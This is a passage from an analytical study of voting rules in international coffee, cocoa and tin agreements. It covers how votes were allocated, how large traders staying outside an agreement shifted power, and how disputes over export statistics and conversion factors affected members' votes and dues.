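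Brazil's votes did not protect its share of the quotas, which fell from 39.5 per cent in 1962 to about 30 per cent in the 1980s as other countries' exports grew. This suggests that quotas broadly followed market size and that votes mainly affected how quickly they adjusted. The evidence is thin, because there were only a few renegotiations and Brazil's bargaining position also changed for other reasons, including the 1975 frost. In 2002, Barbara Koremenos also studied how governments renegotiated the coffee agreements as bargaining power shifted. Treaties lasting only a few years allowed such adjustments, but they also gave dissatisfied members regular opportunities to refuse.

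### The failure to agree in 1989

The 1983 agreement was due to expire in September 1989, and members could not agree on how to divide quotas after that. Roasters increasingly wanted the mild arabica coffees that Central America and Mexico grew, and these countries wanted a larger share. The United States supported them, and also objected to exporters selling coffee more cheaply to countries outside the agreement. Brazil refused to accept much less than its 30 per cent share. In July 1989 the council suspended quotas, which were never restored, and prices fell steeply.

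The American position had changed since 1962, when the delegation was instructed to stay out of the division of quotas among exporters. The voting rules had always allowed importers to intervene, because every quota decision needed two-thirds of their votes as well as two-thirds of the exporters' votes. An importer that disliked how exporters had divided the market could withhold its consent to any quota.

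American support was probably the only effective leverage available to the countries that wanted larger quotas. On the 1962 figures, Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Nicaragua and Honduras would have had about 135 votes between them, too few to block a decision, let alone pass one. As long as quotas held down their exports, they could not gain many more votes by growing better coffee.

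Brazil could no longer block a decision alone. With 30 per cent of the exports that counted, it would have held about 260 votes, more than 70 short of a blocking share. The United States' share of world imports had also fallen well below the half it took in 1961, so it too would have needed partners. The two-thirds rule made agreement difficult, but no single country could have used it to end the quotas.

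Under a simple majority rule, the other exporters, with about 740 votes, could have imposed a smaller share on Brazil if importers had agreed, but Brazil could then have left. The 1962 agreement required only 90 days' notice, and outside the system Brazil could have sold as much as it liked while the remaining members limited their exports. The others could not easily have started a new treaty without Brazil either. The United Nations record of the 1983 agreement shows that it took effect only once governments with 80 per cent of the votes in each class had joined. Under the same rule, Brazil's 260 votes would have been enough to block a successor to that agreement.

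The voting rules contributed less directly, by giving the most votes to countries that had done well under earlier quotas and requiring a large majority to change how quotas were divided. As demand moved towards mild coffees, the gap between the quotas and what buyers wanted widened each year, but the countries that stood to gain from closing it had little say. By 1989 closing it would have required such a large cut to Brazil's quota that Brazil preferred to have no quotas at all, and the United States also preferred this to keeping the old ones.

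## The cocoa agreements and large states outside the agreements

Brazil could resist a smaller coffee quota in 1989 partly because it was free to leave. Two of the largest cocoa traders had already declined to join cocoa agreements. The United States, the largest importer, never joined one. Côte d'Ivoire (listed as Ivory Coast in the coffee tables) refused to join the 1980 agreement, although it had just become the largest exporter. Vote rules bind only the states that join, so the cocoa agreements show how a council with votes based on trade share works when some of the largest traders are absent.

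### Vote rules from 1972 to 1986

Governments concluded the first cocoa agreement in October 1972. The text in the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1972* (1973) gives exporters and importers 1,000 votes each. Each class shares 100 of these equally among its members and divides the other 900 by market share. With *n* members in a class and a market share of *s*, a member holds

100/*n* + 900*s*

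votes, rounded to a whole number. This is the coffee and tin formula with 100/*n* basic votes per member instead of five. Because the total was fixed, a large trader knew that basic votes could never cost it more than a tenth of a purely proportional share, however many small states joined.

Most decisions needed a simple distributed majority. A "special vote" needed two-thirds of the votes cast in each class, and those votes had to come from at least half of the members present and voting. Four exporters could have supplied two-thirds of their class's votes in 1972, but the headcount rule stopped a few large traders from passing a decision alone. The council needed a special vote to adopt rules for the buffer stock, suspend a member's voting rights, or extend or end the treaty.

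The vote cap was 300, against 400 in coffee and 450 in tin, and the difference matters more than it looks. When every member votes, 400 votes are more than a blocking share on two-thirds decisions and 300 are not. Ghana was the one exporter that the cap affected at first. Its share gave it 330 proportional votes and a few basic ones, roughly a blocking share, and the cap took it back down to 300. Even without the cap Ghana would have needed an ally, because the cocoa treaties had the same repeat-vote rule as the 1962 coffee agreement, which let a proposal pass if only one exporter or importer still opposed it at the third vote. (The cocoa rules now in force allow a state 400 votes and have no third vote, so a single exporter can have a veto.)

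The first two cocoa agreements allocated exporters' proportional votes by basic quotas, which negotiators calculated from production. The third, the 1980 treaty printed in the Irish Treaty Series' *International Cocoa Agreement* (2007), had no export quotas and used average exports over the latest four cocoa years for which final figures were available. All three based importers' votes on a three-year average of imports, but the first two fixed the figures in an annex, while the third updated them every year.

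The next table shows the shares in each treaty's annexes, including those in the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975* (1976).

| Exporter | 1972 treaty: highest annual production since 1964/65 | 1975 treaty: average production, 1969/70 to 1973/74 | 1980 treaty: average exports, 1975/76 to 1978/79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 36.7% | 32.5% | 26.4% |
| Nigeria | 19.5% | 19.6% | 16.9% |
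| Côte d'Ivoire | 14.2% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Brazil | 12.7% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Cameroon | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8.0% |

Counting each country's best year favoured producers whose output had since fallen. Ghana's best year was 42 per cent above its average for 1969/70 to 1973/74, while Côte d'Ivoire's was only 14 per cent above its own. Most of the later change reflects the market itself, as Ivorian exports rose from about 214,000 tonnes in 1975/76 to 325,000 in 1978/79 and Ghana's fell from 404,000 to 240,000.

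### Exporters without a vote on quotas

Some exporters grew only "fine or flavour" cocoa, a speciality product that the treaties separated from ordinary bulk cocoa. From 1972 these exporters could not vote on export quotas or on how the buffer stock was run. The 1975 treaty repeated the rule, and the 1980 treaty kept it only for the buffer stock, because there were no longer any quotas.

Fourteen countries were on the list, among them Ecuador, Indonesia, Jamaica, Madagascar and Venezuela. Their votes were probably limited because the council gave basic quotas to countries that produced bulk cocoa, so a country that grew none had no quota to defend. The limit applied in practice to Ecuador, which ratified the 1980 agreement as an exporting member, according to the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1982). Ecuador could vote on the budget or on admitting a new member, but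 not on how the buffer stock operated.

This rule is an early example of limiting votes to the states that a decision affects. An exporter without a basic quota had no proportional votes. If all 44 exporters listed in the 1972 annexes had joined, each would have had two basic votes, so the rule would have excluded only 28 of the 1,000 votes, two for each of the fourteen exporters without a basic quota. The rule would have been much harder to agree on if one of the fourteen had held 200 votes.

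The rule was also crude. The agreement counted 75 per cent of Papua New Guinea's cocoa and 25 per cent of Costa Rica's as fine, yet both countries kept their full votes on everything. No similar rule applied to importers, whatever kind of cocoa they bought. The rule covered quotas and the buffer stock but did not mention the price range, so fine-cocoa exporters could arguably still vote on the prices that the stock was supposed to defend. They also paid dues on all their votes, even though they could not take part in some decisions.

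Any such rule depends on somebody deciding who is affected. Here the full council controlled the list and could not delegate changes to its executive committee. Such classifications go out of date. Indonesia was an exclusively fine producer in 1972, but the list the council adopted in 2024 counts only 10 per cent of its bean exports as fine. Ecuador, once also exclusively fine, is now at 75 per cent. The 2024 list appears in the newest cocoa treaty, *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026), published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

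### What happens to votes when a large trader stays out

A council calculates market shares from its members' trade, not world trade. If a state with a share *a* of a class's trade stays out, each remaining member's share is divided by 1 − *a*. The class still has 1,000 votes, but they represent less trade.

Côte d'Ivoire's absence in 1981 is a useful example. The 1980 treaty lists combined average exports of 1,155,540 tonnes a year for the nine main bulk exporters, including 260,250 from Côte d'Ivoire. The votes below are calculated from those figures and assume that all the other exporters named in the annexes joined, which would have given each member two basic votes.

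| Exporter | Average exports (thousand tonnes) | Votes with Côte d'Ivoire inside | Votes with Côte d'Ivoire outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 304.5 | 239 | 300 (308 before the cap) |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 260.3 | 205 | – |
| Brazil | 230.3 | 181 | 236 |
| Nigeria | 194.9 | 154 | 200 |
| Cameroon | 92.7 | 74 | 96 |

With Côte d'Ivoire outside the agreement, Brazil gains 55 votes without exporting more cocoa, and Ghana reaches the cap on votes. Ghana and Cameroon together would have been 21 votes short of blocking a special vote if Côte d'Ivoire were a member, but without it they have 62 more than they need. The exporting members' total exports fall from about 1,156,000 tonnes to 895,000, so a unanimous vote of the exporters commits 22.5 per cent less cocoa.

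The United States had almost the same share of imports, 22.54 per cent, as Côte d'Ivoire had of exports. It too would have held about 205 votes, and its absence raised the other importers' shares by the same factor, about 1.29. The ten states of the European Community gained most. If every other listed importer had joined, the Community's share of the imports counted for voting would have risen from 45 to 58 per cent, taking it from a strong blocking position to a majority of the importing class.

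The larger members that remained also paid more. Exporters and importers each financed half of the administrative budget, and each half was split in proportion to votes, so for an unchanged budget these members' dues rose by more than a quarter. The smallest members, which had little besides their basic votes, paid about the same as before. The higher dues give a member that gains influence from a rival's absence some reason to want the rival back. The member probably has a stronger reason in the market, because when a buffer stock buys cocoa and raises the price, exporters outside the agreement sell at the higher price too.

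Joining and then staying away from meetings had much less effect. The 1975 rules, as printed in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt (1977), required members with two-thirds of the votes in each class to be present when a session opened. If this quorum was not met on the first or second day, a simple majority of the votes was enough from the third day, along with a majority of the members in each class. A group of large traders could delay a session for two days by staying away, but the others could then meet without them, and absent members' votes did not count against a proposal.

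Absence now has a far greater effect among cocoa importers. According to UNCTAD's figures for October 2025, the European Union has 947 of the importers' 1,000 votes, although it takes only 51.87 per cent of world imports. Russia and Switzerland are the only other importing members. The United States, Canada, Turkey, the United Kingdom and China are outside the agreement.

If the United States joined this council, its 10.62 per cent of world imports would be about 16 per cent of the members' total. With five basic votes for each state, it would get roughly 140 votes. The European Union would keep about 800 and would still decide every question in its class. Once most of a class has stayed away, the votes the next large state would get under the formula give it little reason to join.

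### The refusals of 1980

The third agreement took four negotiating conferences. The first two had hardly operated because their price ranges were too low for the market of the time, so exporters had chosen to renegotiate. The French government described the outcome in the *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'Accord international de 1980* (Sénat, February 1982), a bill asking parliament to approve the treaty.

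The new price range was 110 to 150 US cents a pound, and a buffer stock of up to 250,000 tonnes was to defend it. Some importers accepted the floor price only with a rule for lowering it automatically. If purchases for the stock reached 100,000 tonnes within twelve months and the market price still stayed below 110 cents, the floor would drop to 106. If the price had still not risen above 106 cents after a further twelve months and another 75,000 tonnes of purchases, the floor would drop to 102.

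The two absent states objected to this compromise for opposite reasons. The United States thought that 110 cents was too high and that the rule for lowering the floor was not severe enough. Côte d'Ivoire rejected any automatic reduction of the floor. This account comes from France, which supported the treaty and was reporting other governments' positions, so it may be simplified, but the objections fit the interests of a large buyer and a large seller.

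According to the French account, American negotiators took a very active part in the talks and won several points in the final text, but their government then stayed out of the agreement. The other parties had made concessions to a country that never accepted the obligations that came with them. This is hard to prevent when the country is the largest buyer, because the others cannot know in advance which concession would be enough to bring it in.

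When France published its bill, the agreement's members accounted for 61 per cent of world imports and 72 per cent of exports. France expected the agreement to work satisfactorily with that coverage, but the buffer stock soon ran out of money while the market price was still below the floor. Had Côte d'Ivoire joined, the agreement would have covered more of the trade. But there was also a large surplus of cocoa, and the buffer stock might well have failed even if every exporter had joined.

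Côte d'Ivoire joined the next agreement, according to the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1986*, which took effect provisionally in January 1987. But in 1988 its agriculture minister told other producers that he did not believe the cocoa organisation would survive, and cocoa futures in New York fell to a twelve-year low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Price Support Pact Shaky*. The country was then growing 29 per cent of the world's cocoa, and a producer of that size could unsettle the market through its minister's remarks at a meeting, without casting a vote.

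### Leverage before the first vote

Large states also had power over whether an agreement took effect. Each of the three cocoa treaties was to take effect once at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of exporters' quotas or exports had joined, along with importers taking 70 per cent of imports. These percentages were based on lists of countries that might join, so a state that stayed out still counted in the total. The vote cap did not apply to this test, so Ghana's full 36.7 per cent counted towards the 80, although it could cast no more than 300 votes in the council.

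The next table shows which states could keep each treaty from taking effect in the ordinary way, calculated from the annexes.

| Treaty | Exporters that could stop it alone | Importers that could stop it once the United States stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Ghana | West Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Soviet Union, France |
| 1975 | Ghana | West Germany, United Kingdom, Netherlands, Soviet Union |
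| 1980 | Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire | West Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Soviet Union |

The United States could not have stopped any of the three agreements by itself, because the other importers accounted for more than the required 70 per cent of imports. But its absence gave other importers leverage. In 1972 the remaining importers had 74.7 per cent between them, including France's 4.9 per cent, so the agreement could not take effect without France. France sent its notification on 30 June 1973, the last day the treaty allowed, and the agreement took effect the same day.

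Small differences in the figures determined who had this power. In the 1980 annex, the other exporters had 77.5 per cent without Côte d'Ivoire, too little to bring the treaty into force, but 80.07 per cent without Brazil, which was just enough. Brazil missed having a veto by less than a tenth of a percentage point, about 850 tonnes of cocoa a year.

Côte d'Ivoire's refusal alone therefore made it impossible to reach the exporters' threshold. The importers' threshold was not met either, because several importers besides the United States had not joined. But the treaty allowed the governments that had accepted it to meet and put it into force among themselves if the thresholds were not met in time. They met in Geneva on 29 and 30 June 1981, without the United States or Côte d'Ivoire, and the agreement took effect provisionally on 1 August, according to the United Nations' *International Cocoa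 Agreement, 1980* (1981).

That fallback removed the absolute veto but left much of the leverage, because governments that meet under such a clause still have to decide whether an agreement among the remaining members is worth running. The European Community did not join the decision at first because some of its members were reluctant, and France says it helped persuade them during July. If the Community had also stayed out, the agreement would have had very few importers.

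A treaty can also apply provisionally for some time before it takes full effect. The 1975 agreement entered into force provisionally in October 1976 and fully in November 1978, according to the status record for the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975*. It expired in March 1980, so it was provisional for more than half its life. Governments applied its rules during the provisional period, which is perhaps why they could tolerate such demanding thresholds.

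The newest coffee agreement has a different kind of threshold. It takes full effect when signatories with two-thirds of the votes in each class have ratified it, as the head of the coffee organisation's staff explained in *Switzerland becomes first country to ratify ICA 2022* (Ralph, 2023). Non-members have no votes, so they cannot hold up the treaty by staying out. Large members have that leverage instead. However, the treaty can begin with only a small part of world trade behind it. With a threshold based on world trade, that weakness would be clear before the treaty started.

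### The United States in and out of the coffee organisation

American governments were wary of commodity agreements well before the cocoa talks. The encyclopedia article *Commodity Agreements, International* describes their policy as ambivalent. Until the early 1960s they had joined only agreements in which the United States was mainly a producer, most importantly the wheat agreement. The coffee agreement of 1962 was a departure, since the country was the largest buyer of coffee and grew almost none.

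The United States stayed in the coffee agreements for three decades. It joined the 1983 agreement provisionally in October 1983 and became a full member in September 1985, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. It left in 1993, after talks on bringing back quotas had failed, and returned in 2005. USTR's *Commodity Agreements*, as archived in October 2012, still listed coffee as one of the two commodity agreements in which the United States took part. At that time importing members accounted for about 80 per cent of world coffee consumption. The United States left again in 2018.

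By 2018 the coffee council had not set a quota for almost thirty years. By leaving, the United States lost its say over the budget, the staff and the organisation's studies, but American roasters could buy coffee as before. Its reasons for leaving a second time are harder to establish than its reasons for refusing to join the cocoa agreement in 1980, but it was clearly not escaping a quota or a price that other members had imposed on it.

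### Would more votes have kept them in?

The stated reasons suggest that more votes would not have brought the United States into the 1980 cocoa agreement. It objected to the floor price in the treaty itself, whereas votes within one class help a state to resist later changes. With all 1,000 of the importers' votes, the United States could have stopped the council from raising prices, but it would still have needed the exporters' agreement to lower the floor, because the council counted the two classes separately.

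Côte d'Ivoire objected to a rule that lowered the floor price automatically, without a vote, if purchases reached a set amount and the price stayed low. Having more votes would not have helped it stop such a cut. It might have accepted a treaty that required the council to approve each cut, since it could then have looked for allies among the other exporters. But that would have made the floor harder to lower, and the United States already thought it was too hard to lower.

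Negotiators could have offered both states a veto without giving them more votes, but they would have had to change two rules. With about 205 votes each, the two states fell well short of a blocking share. If special votes had required 80 per cent in each class, 201 votes would have been enough to defeat a proposal. The treaty would also have had to drop the rule that a lone opponent lost at the third vote. With both changes, Ghana would have gained a veto too, as would any two or three medium-sized traders acting together. A veto might have reassured a state worried about future decisions, but neither of the two states gave that worry as its reason for staying out.

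The coffee and tin cases support the same conclusion, but with less certainty. The United States entered the coffee agreement with the maximum of 400 votes and eventually left. It held more votes than any other consumer in the Fifth Tin Agreement but stayed out of the Sixth, as did Brazil and Bolivia. Because dues rise with votes, a larger vote in the coffee organisation of 2018 would have meant higher dues for influence over a body that no longer controlled the market.

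On the other hand, a blocking share may well have helped to bring the United States into the coffee agreement. No government says publicly that it would have joined for another hundred votes, so stated reasons probably understate how much votes matter. The opposite demands of 1980 are better evidence than stated reasons. The two states disagreed about where the floor price should be and how easily it should fall, and no division of votes could have given both the treaty they wanted.

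## Export statistics, certificates of origin and disputes over the figures

Most of a member state's votes on a council depend on trade figures that its own officials usually supply. For coffee, an error can enter at any step between the shipment and the vote. Customs officers and a certifying agency record the shipment, and the exporting government reports it to the organisation's staff in London. The staff convert any processed coffee into its raw equivalent, average the figures over four calendar years, and put a vote table to the council.

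Small errors in export statistics seldom change a country's votes. On the 2025/26 figures, an exporting country needs about 133,000 bags a year, or 8,000 tonnes, for each proportional vote. A government that overstated its exports in only one of the four years counted would have to add about 533,000 bags to gain a vote, which is more than El Salvador exports in an average year.

### Customs records and certificates of origin

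Bilder describes certificates of origin as a means of policing export quotas, but they remained in use after the quotas ended. The 2007 agreement, as published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, still requires one for every export, to collect statistics and establish how much coffee each exporting member has shipped.

The exporting country controls most of the certification process. It chooses the certifying agency, subject to approval by the International Coffee Organization, whose *List of exporting countries and their country codes, ICO Certifying Agents* (2026) names the approved agencies and the ports they cover. That agency and the country's customs service fill in the certificate, according to the official instructions reproduced in *Mẫu Giấy chứng nhận xuất xứ (C/O) không ưu đãi mẫu ICO* (2025), a copy of the form from the provincial government of Lai Châu, Vietnam.

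If an agency certified more coffee than left the port, its country would gain votes from other exporters. Importers' own records of what arrived are the best check on these figures, but importers have little reason to object because they would lose no votes.

Export figures can also differ when nobody has falsified them. Comunicaffe, a coffee-trade news site, notes that Vietnamese customs data include coffee in bonded warehouses that has not yet left the country, so the customs total for a given period usually exceeds physical exports. If the coffee ships a few months later, the difference is only one of timing.

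### Smuggled coffee, cocoa and tin

Certificates are least reliable when somebody has a reason to lie about where goods came from. Under the coffee quotas, exporters sold surplus coffee at a discount to countries outside the agreement. Traders could then buy it there and bring it into member countries with forged or reused papers. People in the trade called it "tourist coffee". If members paid 120 cents a pound and outsiders 70 (invented prices), a trader could make up to $66 on each 60-kilogram bag, before freight and false papers.

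This dispute was about quotas and prices. From 1976, only exports to importing members counted towards votes, so a correctly recorded sale to a non-member earned the exporter no votes. False papers could in principle have counted the coffee towards another exporter's votes. But the United States complained in 1989 about the cheap sales themselves, and there is no sign that any government wanted the votes.

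Cocoa smuggling in West Africa arose because farmers near a border sold on whichever side paid more. In the late 1970s, Ghana's official price was often worth much less than the price across the border. Smuggling probably explains part of the fall in Ghana's recorded exports between 1975/76 and 1978/79, and part of the Ivorian rise. The export records cannot show how large a part, because they count Ghanaian cocoa shipped from Ivorian ports as Ivorian.

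The next table shows how votes would change if an invented 50,000 tonnes a year were moved from Ghana's export figure to Côte d'Ivoire's. This assumes that the average exports in the 1980 cocoa treaty are correct and that both countries are members of the agreement.

| Exporter | No smuggling | Smuggling in one year of four | Smuggling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 239 | 229 | 200 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 205 | 214 | 244 |

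Côte d'Ivoire stayed out of that agreement, so cocoa smuggled there from Ghana would have disappeared from the members' figures, and every other exporting member would have gained a few votes at Ghana's expense. If Côte d'Ivoire had joined, persistent smuggling on this scale would have made it the largest holder of votes. The Ghanaian government had a more pressing reason to stop the smuggling, because it was losing export revenue and foreign currency.

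In Southeast Asia, miners and dealers smuggled tin, much of it through Singapore, to avoid export quotas and taxes. The smuggled metal also contributed to the Tin Council's collapse in 1985. The same percentage determined a producing country's votes and its quota, so unrecorded output could reduce both. If a tenth of Thailand's production had gone unrecorded when the council set the votes of October 1979, Thailand would have lost about 14 of its 167 votes and Malaysia would have gained about six. The smugglers were again after money, but a producing country's government that ignored them stood to lose tax revenue and possibly votes.

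### Reports to the secretariat

Missing reports are a more common problem than false ones. The International Coffee Organization's *Report on the ICO Technical Statistics Workshop* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting in Addis Ababa, where the organisation's staff called certificates the "statistical backbone" of its trade data. Thirty-five people from ten African countries attended, and none of them used the organisation's statistical database or had heard of it. Their countries had too few staff for coffee statistics, and the database often rejected files because of inconsistent data or differences in language. The organisers advised them to send incomplete figures on time rather than complete ones late.

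An incomplete report lowers a country's recorded exports unless someone fills in the missing data. Figures for several small exporters look like estimates. In the International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025), every annual figure for the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Sierra Leone is a multiple of 100, which would be unlikely if the figures were totals from individual certificates.

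Later corrections can be large for the country concerned. The table for 2023/24 put Papua New Guinea's 2022 exports at 693,144 bags, and the table for 2025/26 raised this to 892,446, an increase of 29 per cent. Burundi's figure rose by 67 per cent. Averaged over four years, neither correction was worth half a vote.

The treaties penalize unpaid dues much more heavily than missing statistics. A coffee member that has not paid its dues within six months loses its vote until it pays. A member that sends no statistics for two years, and neither explains why nor asks for help, faces only unspecified "initiatives" by the council. The 2007 agreement commits members to provide all the information it needs to function. The 2022 agreement, in the UK Government's printing, weakens this duty by adding "where possible" and an exception for confidential information.

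The International Coffee Organization (2022) says its staff compare members' reports with other official data and raise major discrepancies with the country's statisticians. Members can also query the figures each year before the council sets the votes. For 2025/26 the organisation circulated its figures on 23 July and asked for any changes, each with an official source, by 1 September. It addressed this request to "the Members concerned", so the procedure seems better suited to correcting a government's own figures than to challenging a rival's.

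### Vietnam's dues and votes

One documented dispute comes from Vietnam, though it was about dues. In September and October 2021 the Vietnam Coffee-Cocoa Association wrote to the International Coffee Organization, asking it to waive £20,980 of a £190,284 contribution. That bill was based on the secretariat's figures, which the council had approved, but the association argued that certificates of origin implied a contribution of £169,304.

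The association's request concerned only the money, although exports low enough to cut the bill by 11 per cent would also have cut Vietnam's votes by about 11 per cent. Vietnam's coffee exporters pay the contribution but officials cast the votes, which helps to explain the request.

Vietnam's recorded exports have since fallen sharply. The International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2023) gives 20.5 million bags for 2019 and 11.7 million for 2021. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are only about 8 million each. Yet a US Department of Agriculture report, relayed by the commodities broker StoneX, forecast exports of 27 million bags for the year from October 2021 and 26.65 million for the next. Coffee held in bonded warehouses could explain a gap for a few months, but hardly one of this size over several years. This is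 a guess, but a change from customs data to certificates might explain more of it, since the association said that certificates gave the lower total.

The gap is large enough to affect a veto. The table below shows the exporters' votes for 2025/26, recalculated as if Vietnam had averaged 27 million bags a year instead of the recorded 11.1 million. The last two columns exclude the 14 exporters that the council had suspended for persistent arrears.

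| Exporter | All members, recorded exports | All members, Vietnam at 27 million | Without suspended members, recorded exports | Without suspended members, Vietnam at 27 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89 | 181 | 97 | 199 |
| Brazil | 325 | 283 | 358 | 311 |
| Colombia | 94 | 82 | 103 | 90 |

If every exporting country had paid its dues, the higher figure for Vietnam would have taken Brazil below the 301 votes it needs for a veto. With 14 exporting countries suspended, Brazil would have kept its veto by ten votes. Vietnam's dues would have roughly doubled. If Vietnam's recorded figure is too low, its exporters save money and other exporting countries, especially Brazil, hold votes that belong to Vietnam.

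### Conversion to raw equivalent

Countries also export coffee and cocoa in processed forms, which weigh less than the beans that went into them. The processed weight is multiplied by a conversion factor to get its raw equivalent. The coffee factor is 1.19 for roasted coffee and 2.6 for soluble (instant) coffee, so 1,000 tonnes of soluble coffee count as 2,600 tonnes of green beans, or about 43,300 bags. Without a factor, a country would lose votes by processing its own crop into soluble coffee.

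The International Cocoa Organization converts cocoa products to their equivalent in beans by multiplying the weight of paste by 1.25, butter by 1.33, and cake and powder by 1.18. These factors are roughly consistent with one another. A tonne of beans makes 0.8 tonnes of paste. If a factory presses this into 0.4 tonnes of butter and 0.4 tonnes of cake, the factors convert these back to 1.004 tonnes of beans.

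If the conversion factor is too high, processors get credit for beans they never used. Suppose factories now need only 2.1 tonnes of green coffee to make a tonne of soluble. With a factor of 2.6, a soluble exporter gets credit for an extra half tonne of green coffee per tonne of soluble, so it gains votes at the expense of green coffee exporters and pays higher dues.

Premixed coffee, such as sachets of instant coffee with sugar and creamer, is harder to convert to green beans because its coffee content varies. The International Coffee Organization's *ICO conversion factors* (2026) estimates that content at between 10 and 40 per cent. At the soluble coffee factor of 2.6, a hundred tonnes of premix would represent between 26 and 104 tonnes of green beans. If a clerk recorded the whole weight as soluble coffee, it would count as 260 tonnes.

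Trade data often do not distinguish premix from soluble coffee, and the staff class doubtful cases as soluble. The records may also be inconsistent from year to year. Premix rose from 0.7 per cent of producing countries' exports in 2019 to 2.2 per cent in 2020, then fell back to 0.6 per cent. Soluble coffee's share moved the other way and the combined share stayed close to 9 per cent, so the change looks more like reclassification than a one-year rise in premix exports.

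### The 2026 dispute over coffee factors

The 2022 coffee agreement requires a review of the existing conversion factors and, for the first time, a factor for premixed coffee. When the council adopted the agreement, it asked the head of its staff to prepare both before the treaty took effect. On 19 February 2026 the secretariat proposed to send members a questionnaire and consult the industry, as it had done in earlier reviews.

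Brazil's delegate asked why the review was necessary and how it would affect members' contributions, especially those of producing countries. The International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026) records that he later asked which countries would be most affected, and suggested the main soluble coffee exporters, which he listed as Brazil, Côte d'Ivoire, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. He said that any change in Brazil's contribution would involve several ministries and that the government would have to justify it from the text of the treaty. He also objected that members had received no papers on the proposal before the meeting.

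El Salvador supported Brazil and objected that arabica and robusta coffee give different yields and should not share a conversion factor. Separate factors would be more accurate, but officials would then have to know which species went into each jar, and many products are blends. Papua New Guinea's delegate thought the factor for soluble coffee, in use since the 1970s, might be out of date because technology had improved. He expected the factors for roasted, decaffeinated and liquid coffee to stay the same. The European Union asked for the questionnaire early because it had to consult 27 member states.

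The organisation's chief economist replied that the effect on contributions would probably be limited. The last change to the factors, in 2011, had concerned decaffeinated coffee, and reviews in 2016 and 2019 had changed none of them.

On 21 May the secretariat supported this with a simulation. Raising or lowering the factors for soluble and premixed coffee by up to 20 per cent changed no exporter's total by more than three votes, and raising the roasted factor by up to 6 per cent changed none by more than one. Three votes correspond to about 0.15 per cent of the organisation's budget and less than 1 per cent of Brazil's total votes. Côte d'Ivoire has only eight proportional votes, so even if it exported only soluble coffee, it would lose about two if the soluble factor fell by 20 per cent.

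The simulation did not fully answer Brazil's question, however, because it covered only exporting members and used the rules of the 2007 agreement, under which dues follow votes and exporters' votes depend on volume alone. The new factors are meant for the 2022 agreement, which gives value equal weight with volume and bases dues on each member's imports and exports together. Importers re-export a lot of roasted and soluble coffee, which makes up about 70 per cent of all re-exports by countries not classed as exporters. Under the new rules, a higher roasted factor would thus raise some importers' dues and reduce the share that exporters of green coffee pay.

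The minutes record questions about money, procedure and science, but none about votes. Brazil may even have stood to gain, because if Papua New Guinea's delegate was right about technology, the soluble factor should fall and the main soluble exporters would owe less. It seems more likely that Brazil was resisting an unpredictable bill than defending its voting power.

Voting power could still settle the matter. The secretariat proposed a survey in the second half of 2026 and a council decision in March 2027. If the council cannot agree, the existing factors stay in force under the treaty. Brazil has more than 301 votes, so it could block any new factor for soluble coffee by itself and keep the old one. Premixed coffee has no existing factor, which gives every member more reason to compromise.

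### Averages, published figures and the fallback clause

Averaging protects members' votes from a bad harvest or a mistake in one year. The next table shows how many votes Vietnam would have had if the council had used each year's recorded exports separately.

| Calendar year | Vietnam's recorded exports (million bags) | Votes on that year alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20.5 | 144 |
| 2020 | 12.5 | 97 |
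| 2021 | 11.7 | 93 |
| 2022 | 16.9 | 129 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 69 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 62 |

With four-year averages, the formula gives 117 votes for 2023/24 and 89 for 2025/26, a much smaller drop than some of the drops between single years. But averaging does not correct an error that recurs every year, and a one-off error affects the votes for four years unless somebody corrects the original figure. Cocoa votes use three-year averages, so they respond faster to changes in trade but give each error more weight.

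The cocoa treaty also ties votes to the last three years of data in the latest issue of the organisation's *Quarterly Bulletin of Cocoa Statistics*. This makes it harder for a government to produce a more convenient figure just before the council sets the votes. A committee open to all members reviews the bulletin, so rivals can object. But the bulletin depends on national statistics, and if these record smuggled cocoa under the wrong country, publication does not correct the error.

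The treaty also lets the cocoa council choose another statistical basis for votes if "difficulties" arise in determining or updating the usual one. It does not define "difficulties" or limit the choice, so the council could presumably use production, importers' records or an older set of years, though the vote cap would still apply.

The clause would help if war or a collapsed customs service left a large exporter without data, but it would help much less in a dispute over whose data are right. Members would choose the new basis using their existing votes, so an exporter with enough votes to block a decision could reject any basis that reduced its share.

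### Errors in the vote table

A vote table can be wrong even when the trade figures behind it are right. The European Union's average imports for 2021 to 2024 were 81,214,653 bags in the figures circulated in July 2025, but 104,289,764 in the vote table that the International Coffee Organization put to its council that October. The difference of 23,075,111 bags is exactly the combined imports of the other six importing members, after a small revision to Japan's figure. Almost certainly, someone entered the total for all importers in the Union's row. Adding the other six members' imports again then raised the total for importing members to 127.4 million bags.

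The mistake changed nobody's votes or dues. The formula would give the Union about 756 votes on the correct figure and about 795 on the wrong one, but the cap limits it to 666 in both cases. The other six divide the remaining 334 according to their own imports, which the table listed correctly.

The cap had already absorbed an earlier jump in the Union's import figure. The International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2021) put the Union's imports for 2019 at 53.0 million bags, and the table two years later put them at 80.1 million. Counting trade between the Union's own member states would produce such a rise. The organisation has made much smaller changes through its formal correction process. In September 2023 it reissued its figures with revised data for two members, and one revision added 33 bags to Japan's 2022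 imports, previously given as 7,403,924.

### Why incentives pull both ways

Under the 2007 coffee agreement and the current cocoa agreement, a member that reports more trade gains votes and pays higher dues. The council's powers determine which effect matters more. When coffee quotas depended partly on past exports, a larger recorded total could bring a larger quota as well as more votes, so governments had good reason to overstate their exports if they could get matching certificates.

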